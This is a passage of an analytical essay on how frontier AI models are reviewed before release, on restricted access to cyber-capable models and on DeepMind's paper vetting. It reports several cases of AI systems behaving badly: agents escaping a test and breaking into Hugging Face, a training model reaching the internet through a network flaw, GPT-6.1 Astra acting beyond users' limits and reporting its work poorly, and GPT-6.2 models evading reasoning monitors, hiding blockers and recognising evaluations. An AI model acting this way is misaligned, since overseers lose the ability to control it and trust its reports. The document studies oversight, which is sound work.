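- a short, anonymous reason for each decision
- what happened to approved candidates, and to refused ones that went ahead elsewhere
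- how often a second panel approved the same requests, and how reviewers did on planted files
- an estimate of how many sound and unsound candidates stayed away, with its margin of error and the standard that the raters used

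## Review of AI models before release

Reviewers seem to approve most of the new AI models they assess before release. The table lists decisions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems that became public in 2025 and 2026. Its first row comes from OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lists systems whose safety findings the company had published. The main sources for 2026 are AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*.

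| System | Date | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 | Early 2025 | OpenAI | Approved |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | US government | Blocked after launch, then approved for a small group |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | US government | Blocked after launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | OpenAI and US government | Approved for about 20 customers, general release delayed until July |
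| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Approved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Refused |
| OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity model | November 2026 | OpenAI | Approved for vetted security teams only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | OpenAI | Approved |

OpenAI approved nine of the ten systems on which it made a decision, or 90%, if limited releases count as approvals. The number of approvals is higher, because the company released other models in these two years. The number of refusals may be higher too, and eight unannounced refusals would lower the 90% to 50%. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the GPT-6.1 decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, but developers may do this more often than they announce it.

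A company can also keep training a weak model until it passes. Outsiders would then see one approval and no refusals, as they do when an aircraft manufacturer fixes a design before the formal decision.

The government's record is too short for an approval rate to mean much. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the government stepped in, so its decisions on those two models are more like taking a drug off the market than refusing to approve one.

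### How OpenAI reviews its own models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage.

During research, the model runs in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep it away from outside systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI has since cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and added several layers of isolation.

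During internal deployment, OpenAI's staff use the model in their own work. They can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, so a sandbox protects much less. OpenAI then relies more on monitoring and on the model's alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. During external deployment, when customers can use the model, the company also has to prevent misuse.

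OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets the company's rules for release and defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It judges how much risk remains and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

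The committee's power to stop a release is less clear. The Decoder reported in 2024 that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the security concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including over releases. Zico Kolter chairs the committee. Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026 after working at the federal government's centre for AI standards, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Press reports attribute the refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI as a company, so they don't show whether the committee has ever used its power.

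A drug company can hide its doubts from the regulator, but OpenAI's reviewers work for the applicant and can see its internal test results. The drawback of this arrangement is that the leaders who make the final decision also answer for OpenAI's revenue.

Suppose a release would earn a developer 100 and carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost society 50,000. The expected harm is 500. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost customers, it expects to gain 100 and lose 50, so its leaders have a financial reason to approve the release. Society would still be worse off unless users gained more than 400 from the model beyond what they paid. Even if an internal review estimated these figures correctly and recommended against the release, the leaders could still approve it.

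Staffing affects the review too. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives an argument for the split: staff on a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on. Spreading the work across product teams puts reviewers closer to the models. But each team then has to decide which problems to raise, and as with other referrals, the advisory group can't review a problem that nobody passes on.

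### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on safety cases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

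OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It accepts that an AI safety case will be hard to make as rigorous as an aircraft's, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. IT之家 reports that in November OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

Such an argument can go wrong by assuming that two safeguards fail independently. Suppose a developer claims that a model will not reach the internet unnoticed during training. Tests suggest that the sandbox fails in one run out of 100 and that the monitoring system misses one escape in 10. If the two failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in one run out of 1,000. But a model that is clever enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be good at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor misses half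 of the escapes by such models, the figure is one run in 200, five times the developer's estimate, even though both of the developer's measurements were correct.

OpenAI's record offers some evidence for both kinds of failure. On 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-6.2 safety document, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. OpenAI's new "Control Room" system can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, but somebody has to notice the problem and give the order.

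People who write a safety case usually want their project to go ahead, so people who don't share that wish should review it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the outside assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will test whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. As ITPro describes the agreements, the assessors can investigate and report but have no vote on a release.

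### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and announced on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe. It was also less reliable at explaining what it had done.

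OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. Jain also said there is a trade-off in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

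Here the trade-off was between caution and persistence. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program, but the model can't access a file it needs. A cautious model stops and asks, while a persistent one looks for another way to get the file. That is useful if the user gave it the wrong folder, but dangerous if someone locked the file for a reason. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished, and Jain said finding the right balance was difficult.

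The stated reason for the refusal was the model's behaviour, rather than a High or Critical level of capability. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the reports don't name the evaluations or give a pass mark, so the exact standard is unknown.

The refusal was probably not based on a rule that a new model must be no worse than the last one. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the refusal. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026, "Blocker Deception"). If any decline in honest reporting had been enough for a refusal, GPT-6.2 Astra should have been refused too.

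The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have weighed it against improvements elsewhere. OpenAI may also have lowered its standard for release. Bloomberg reported that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so commercial pressure could have played a part, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell these explanations apart.

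The refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't look like a ban, because OpenAI could revise its work and try again, unlike the researchers who faced the fetal tissue board. OpenAI said what was wrong, planned to find the cause, and continued to refine the underlying model. It isn't public whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of GPT-6.1 or came from a separate line of training.

### The US government's review

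In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that allows federal officials up to 30 days to check a leading AI model for national security dangers before the developer releases it. MeriTalk's account implies an earlier check, before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The order described participation as voluntary and left the details to a framework that officials had not yet finished.

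Anthropic had already caused worry earlier in the year by warning that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, which malicious hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed everyone in Washington in April, though Sacks thought there was "some truth" in the warning.

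Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Days later the government barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone* reports that the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos while testing it. A legal start-up sued the government, claiming that losing Fable had done "existential" harm to its business.

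On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos. This decision makes more sense if officials were judging the users as well as the models, because a few known organisations could pose less risk with the stronger model than the general public would with the weaker one.

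Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his field believed there was a factual basis for the government action that took Fable offline. The company had a later version, Fable 5.2, on the market by November, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI announced its own restriction on the same day in June. At the administration's request, it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI judged that Sol did not cross its risk threshold and was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, but acknowledged that the model could pose unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. Sol had therefore already passed the company's review when the government asked for the restriction. OpenAI made the model generally available in July.

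The companies accepted these limits but objected to making them permanent. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same point in a staff memo and wrote that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, objected that appointees were deciding, without any law, process or oversight, who got the model.

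### Whether a voluntary review is voluntary

A developer that skips a voluntary review saves the waiting time, but it may worry that the government will act against its model later. Suppose each day of delay costs one day's sales. A 30-day review then costs 30. If skipping it carries a chance $q$ of a block lasting $B$ days, the developer does better to take part when

$$q \times B > 30$$

If a block would last 100 days, a 30-day review is worthwhile once the chance of a block exceeds 30%. Even a certain 14-day block would not justify the review on lost sales alone. By 26 June, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks, and nobody outside the government could say when it would return. A developer watching this would have to allow for a much longer block and for customers who leave for good. The events of June therefore gave developers a strong reason to volunteer, whatever the order said. Tech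 Brew also reports that Meta had come under pressure to submit its models.

### The unpublished framework

The government finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Days earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that developers still didn't know how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was really voluntary. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the finished framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it.

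The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 3 December, officials met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX about a separate agreement, the White House accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to have an in-house team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

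These dates concern the companies' own controls. They could make the six developers' internal reviews more alike, because each would have auditors and board committees looking at the same commitments. A developer can't tell from the dates what the government looks for during its 30 days.

### Does a gate lead to more testing and later releases?

*Certified Safe* proposed a much stronger system in 2024. A developer of the largest models would need a regulator's approval twice, once before large-scale training and again before deployment. The developer would have to show by experiment that its model was safe, as a drug company does. This requirement is meant to make companies produce more evidence and wait until it is good before they sell.

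Releases seem to have come later. OpenAI gave up its October launch, and the government's request delayed general access to Sol. OpenAI says its new safety measures slow its releases but make it more confident about going ahead. The added safety monitoring increases the computing needed during development by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

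It is harder to show that review caused the additional testing, because much of it followed accidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks and given to a limited number of staff. While using it, they saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations.

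The outside assessments are better evidence that a gate, or at least government pressure, has an effect. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. But the company had worked with outside evaluators for years, and it was facing a lawsuit from California and public anger over Hugging Face, so it might have signed similar agreements without the accord.

More testing also helps less if models behave differently during tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. thezvi argues that similar scores on the alignment tests therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Still, a reviewer should give less weight to 1,000 passed tests if the model could tell it was being tested.

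Delaying a model's release reduces risk only if somebody uses the delay to prepare. In early November OpenAI allowed only vetted security teams to use its most capable cybersecurity model. About two weeks later it put models with comparable abilities on general sale. If the vetted teams could fix 10 of 100 serious flaws each week, 80 would remain when attackers got similar tools. Two weeks can make a significant difference to a team that needs to repair one important system, but it helps everybody else only a little.

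OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. That is compatible with OpenAI's complaint about Sol, because a public body with known rules would be very different from officials approving customers one at a time. OpenAI would also benefit if its competitors had to wait for the same review.

### Do secret criteria favour the firms that have seen them?

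In August the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while others have to work without seeing the framework.

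In a hypothetical review that depends on five tests, a company that has read the framework runs those five. One that hasn't might run 20 to be safe, and could still miss one that matters. If each test costs 2 and approval is worth 100, the informed company spends 10 and the other spends 40. A small company that puts its chance of approval at 30% would expect a return of 30, so it would give up if it had to spend 40, but would apply if it knew the criteria and could spend 10.

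Open-source developers have an additional problem because they publish the model itself for anyone to download. They can't offer it to 20 approved customers first and everyone else later, as OpenAI agreed to do with Sol, or take it offline, as Anthropic can. A reviewer with doubts about an open model therefore has to either approve it for everyone or refuse it. But these limits also justify more caution with an open model, because nobody can correct a false approval.

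The White House could publish the review's scope, timetable and standard for approval while keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams. It may have a reason to withhold the exact tests for dangerous cyber abilities, because developers could use them to train a model to pass, and foreign governments might learn what American officials fear most.

The record so far shows unequal access to the rules, but no unequal outcomes. The framework isn't publicly known to have delayed or discouraged any small developer. The three models that the government restricted in June all belonged to two of the largest developers, whose size and contacts in Washington didn't protect them. But those restrictions came before the framework existed, and a small developer that gave up on a release probably wouldn't make the news.

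### Models that stay inside the company

An AI model that fails its review may still have thousands of users among its developer's staff, whereas a drug that fails has no patients outside trials. The company can give the model access to valuable code and systems, and the public may never learn that it exists.

OpenAI's worst known incidents in 2026 involved models during tests, training or internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal evaluation, with safeguards reduced to allow a full test of their cyber abilities. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California alleges in its lawsuit that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A check required only before public release would not have prevented the July attack or the escape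 of 20 September.

These incidents show that a model can cause harm before customers can use it. They don't prove that internal use is more dangerous than release. Only a released model is available to any criminal who subscribes, and harm by ordinary users may be harder to trace to a particular model than an attack by a company's own agents.

OpenAI agrees that the danger starts before release, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. In response, it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Its three-stage review covers internal deployment as well as release. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, which now includes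 GPT-6.2 Astra because of its cyber abilities.

OpenAI's protections are probably still weaker for internal use of a model than for public release. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for safety and alignment when it releases a model to users, which suggests a lower bar for use by staff. Its commitment for models at the High level also applies to deployment, and the explicit requirement for safeguards during development begins only at Critical. This matters most for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, because the developer's own laboratory is an obvious place to use it.

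GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for self-improvement, though an unreleased model may have reached that level earlier. According to thezvi, OpenAI increased its monitoring and alignment checks in response, but he doubts they would be enough in a serious case.

OpenAI has begun to publish some information about internal use of its models. The safety document for GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 70 pages, but its section on internal deployment takes up at most one page. A longer section describes an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating how the company's staff use Codex, its coding tool. The outside assessors may add more information, because Apollo will have access to some of OpenAI's unreleased models.

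The first gate in *Certified Safe* is meant to solve this problem by requiring a developer to get approval before it has a powerful model to use internally. But a reviewer at that point has no finished model to test, and would have to judge the developer's plans, security and experience with earlier models. False refusals would be especially hard to find, because the refused model would never exist. OpenAI's idea of requiring documentation before continuing a training run falls between the two gates. Reviewers could look at a partly trained model and stop training before it became more capable, but they would again be the company's own.

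### Models held back, changed or never submitted

OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra and then decided not to release it, which is a clear case of refusal rather than deterrence. GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to deterrence, because the model met OpenAI's own standard but OpenAI restricted it after the government asked. Nobody outside OpenAI and the government knows what would have happened if OpenAI had declined.

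OpenAI has also made changes before release. It found that the two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted what they would refuse. thezvi judges that this partly fixed the problem. The long-task model led to new evaluations and improved alignment training. In both cases OpenAI was responding to a fault it had found. It may also have expected its reviewers to object, but it hasn't said so.

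No developer is publicly known to have kept a model from review because it expected a refusal, but this is weak evidence that none has. A developer can stop training a model that might be refused, merge the useful parts into the next one, or keep the model for its own staff, and it has little reason to announce any of these decisions. The best evidence would be a list of the large training runs each developer started, including what happened to each model and why. Outside assessors who already have access to unreleased models and internal documents could compile this list without publishing the technical details.

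## Requests for access to restricted AI models, and review of AI research papers

Few companies ask to release a leading AI model, but thousands of people ask to use one that its developer has restricted. Scientists at AI companies may also need permission to publish their papers. Both kinds of review probably receive enough requests for someone to count the applicants who give up, which was hardly possible for a pathogen review group that saw four projects.

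### Four routes to a restricted model

Developers restrict models that are very good at cybersecurity because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief get in. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a Mythos model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program serves a wider group of security workers. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Developers and the US government also jointly choose a list of "trusted partners" for access.

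| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak | Trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, later reportedly with government approval | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier | OpenAI, reportedly with government approval for some partners | Developers and the government |
| Main criteria | Harm that an attack on the partner's software could do | Identity, type of work, security controls | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to cybersecurity | Use in protecting critical infrastructure, with no detailed criteria published |
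| Waiting time | Not published | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier | Not published | Not published |
| After a refusal | No procedure published | Reapply after seven days | Sometimes another attempt | No procedure published |
| Applicants | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Approvals | About 200 organisations by June 2026 | Not published | "Thousands", second-hand | More than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

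Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added about 150 more in June. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also set aside up to \$100 million in free use of the model (*Claude Project Glasswing*), so the price probably deterred few partners.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it with a paid account and a photo ID. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on systems to test their defences, and is available only to organisations, for up to 75 people each. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and is limited to 25 people.

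In October Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an organisation access. It may be unable to confirm who the organisation is, or the organisation's main business may not be defence against attacks. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

Anthropic's target time for deciding requests has changed with the programme. It was two business days in July and seven in October. By December it was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. A testing firm that works for clients waits about a week longer, because it needs a second approval for outside work and can't request it until it has the first.

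Anthropic doesn't describe a formal appeal. An applicant can't correct an application after submitting it, but can send a better one seven days after a refusal. An organisation that asks for a high tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. In September Anthropic (2026) told an approved organisation that it could use a special form to report a wrongly blocked request.

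OpenAI offers two tiers of access. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse fewer defensive requests, but only businesses can apply for Daybreak Red, which adds models built for cybersecurity. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Applicants who fail verification may get another attempt. OpenAI says its support staff can't overrule the result or give details of the checks behind it. The only public figure on approvals comes from AlgeriaTech, a news site, which reports that the programme has reached thousands of verified defenders. An approval rate can't be calculated from that figure without the number of applicants.

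### The government's list

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind the 30-day reviews, also provides for the trusted partners. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then work with the government to select the partners that get these models early. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an excluded company would have to sue under some other law.

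Companies evidently want to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and a commitment to keep collaborating.

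It isn't clear which officials keep the list. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, links the government's control over access to a programme called Gold Eagle. But Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find, and the order covers the clearinghouse and the trusted partners in separate sections.

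In April, before the list took shape, the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. Officials were worried about security, but also that Anthropic had too little computing capacity and that new users would slow down the government's own work, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. This suggests that concerns other than security can influence the list. A company refused because of limited computing capacity doesn't learn whether it would have been a safe user.

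In June, the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved organisations. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, objected that nobody knew how the government had picked them, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. All the approved organisations were American, although Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries.

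### Who gives up, and what they do instead

Identity checks are a burden that should favour sound applicants. An honest researcher spends a few minutes showing a passport, while a criminal gives the police a name to look for. Anthropic also normally keeps records of what approved users do, which makes misuse riskier. However, a criminal with a stolen identity avoids much of this risk, and record-keeping is a heavy burden for some honest applicants. For example, a tester whose client forbids outside storage of its data may be unable to use the programme.

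The extra evidence required for Red Team Access is harder for small firms to provide. A firm without a recognised accreditation normally has to be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and document recent work. Two experienced testers who have just left a large company to start their own would fail the age requirement. However, Anthropic also lets a firm qualify with recent credit, in its own name, for finding a publicly recorded flaw. That seems a better test than age because it measures skill directly.

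Few users have said publicly what happened after they were blocked. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its writer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to explain part of a worm that was attacking Claude Code. The tool refused and linked to the verification programme, and the writer opened the programme's form.

Others couldn't apply at all. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Anthropic's form sent them back to Cursor, where there was no way to apply. In another thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user doing defensive work learned that Cursor offered the programme to enterprise teams but not to individuals. By December Anthropic had a procedure for applying through other companies' platforms, so this problem may be smaller now.

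None of the three accounts describes what the person used instead. They might have done the work by hand, switched to another developer's model, or downloaded an open one with weaker safeguards. Refused applicants can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws, so the loss is only partial. In this respect, they are more like an agency that modifies a dam than a drug company that can't sell its drug.

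OpenAI has also withdrawn access because of its own mistake. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, it removed some people from Daybreak Blue and invited them to reapply, without promising to readmit them. OpenAI hasn't said how many people this affected or how many came back. Those figures would help show how many legitimate users were lost to a second round of paperwork.

### The developers' case for a short list

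Anthropic argues that limiting access to a short list gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have the same tools. In June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to the general public. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

The early results support this. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. If so, thousands more users might mostly add to the backlog. Choosing organisations that maintain shared software also makes sense, because everyone who installs a repaired version benefits, including people who could never have joined.

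But repairing other people's code does not help a hospital that wrote its own booking system. Anthropic expects "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 partners were 0.1% of them. The share has presumably risen since October, when Anthropic made Mythos models available in all three tiers of the verification programme.

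OpenAI argues that safeguards should match the user. Under the levels it set out in May, verified defenders faced fewer needless refusals, and the most permissive model required stronger checks. This lets the developer grant limited access instead of only approving or refusing a request, much as a regulator can approve a merger with conditions.

A developer that hosts its own model can also cut off a user it approved by mistake. This should let it set a lower threshold for approval than would be acceptable for a drug or an open model. Some risk remains, because an attacker who has already used the model to find a way into a power company keeps that knowledge after losing the account.

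### Access to biological models

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Anthropic's safeguards on biology. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme that would cover both fields. A model belongs in the highest tier indicated by any one of four factors: its ability, its autonomy, its field of use, or its purpose and safety record. A model for designing biological materials could therefore face tighter limits than a general model of equal ability. Only vetted organisations could use a top-tier model, through a service that records what they do and can cut off their access.

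Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access. This would take the decision away from companies that earn money from approvals. But some of these institutes would need more power than they have now. In September, Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access, and Anthropic hasn't published a reason.

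Any such review also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open model for less than \$200. If applicants who should be refused can download an open model of similar ability, they don't need approval, and the review would mainly burden people who follow the rules.

### DeepMind's review of papers

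AI companies can also restrict knowledge by holding back research, as Google has done. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", in which authors consulted the company's legal, policy and public relations staff.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the report. The newspaper interviewed seven current and former research scientists, who described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, and "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months. One current researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind now publishing the 2017 paper on transformers, the design behind today's language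 models.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to research elsewhere. This reply doesn't contradict the embargo. Neither the reply nor the scientists' accounts show how many papers the new rules stopped.

A six-month delay can amount to a refusal. If rivals have a 10% chance each month of publishing the same idea, there is a 47% chance that one of them will publish it before the delay ends. The paper may still appear, but its authors would lose the credit for being first. A researcher who expects this might not write the paper.

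Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, CEO of the AI company Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). But the reported embargo concerned generative AI, so it isn't clear that it would have covered a protein project.

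### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the data company Zeki. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers and engineers joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

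That is only a correlation, and it has many other possible explanations. Current and former staff mentioned large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Some disliked the shift from open-ended research to products, and that shift could have caused both the publication rules and the departures. The ratio can also fall if the company hires fewer people, even if departures don't increase.

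If the publication rules were a major cause, the biggest losses should be in generative AI, where the rules were strictest. Language and multimodal specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the previous year and 15.6% of those who joined. If two people joined for each one who left, every 100 departures would include about 19 of these specialists, and the matching 200 arrivals about 31. Their number therefore probably rose, although Nolan calls this a net loss and their share of the staff may have fallen. Rivals were also paying heavily for those skills, so even a real loss wouldn't be clear evidence that the publication rules drove people away.

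Of those who left that year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three are commercial rivals that also keep secrets, so a wish to publish freely is unlikely to explain most of these moves. Zeki relied on public information about people and didn't count papers, so its figures can't show whether DeepMind published less.

### Refusals for secrecy and refusals for safety

According to three former researchers, DeepMind was most reluctant to publish papers that competitors could use or that made its Gemini model look bad. Neither concern is about safety. A company is entitled to keep trade secrets, but refusals made to protect them aren't evidence of careful safety screening.

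Suppose scientists submit 100 papers. Ten contain dangerous information, 30 would help competitors, and 3 do both. A board that ignores safety and refuses the 30 papers that would help competitors stops 3 of the 10 dangerous ones. Refusing 30 papers at random would stop the same number on average. Outsiders could still mistake the board's 30% refusal rate for caution.

Protecting a company's reputation can conflict with protecting the public. A paper about a weakness in Gemini might embarrass Google but help other developers find the same weakness in their own models, so suppressing it may leave the public less safe. It could be right to delay the paper until Google has fixed the problem, but then the length of the delay should depend on the repair rather than being set at six months.

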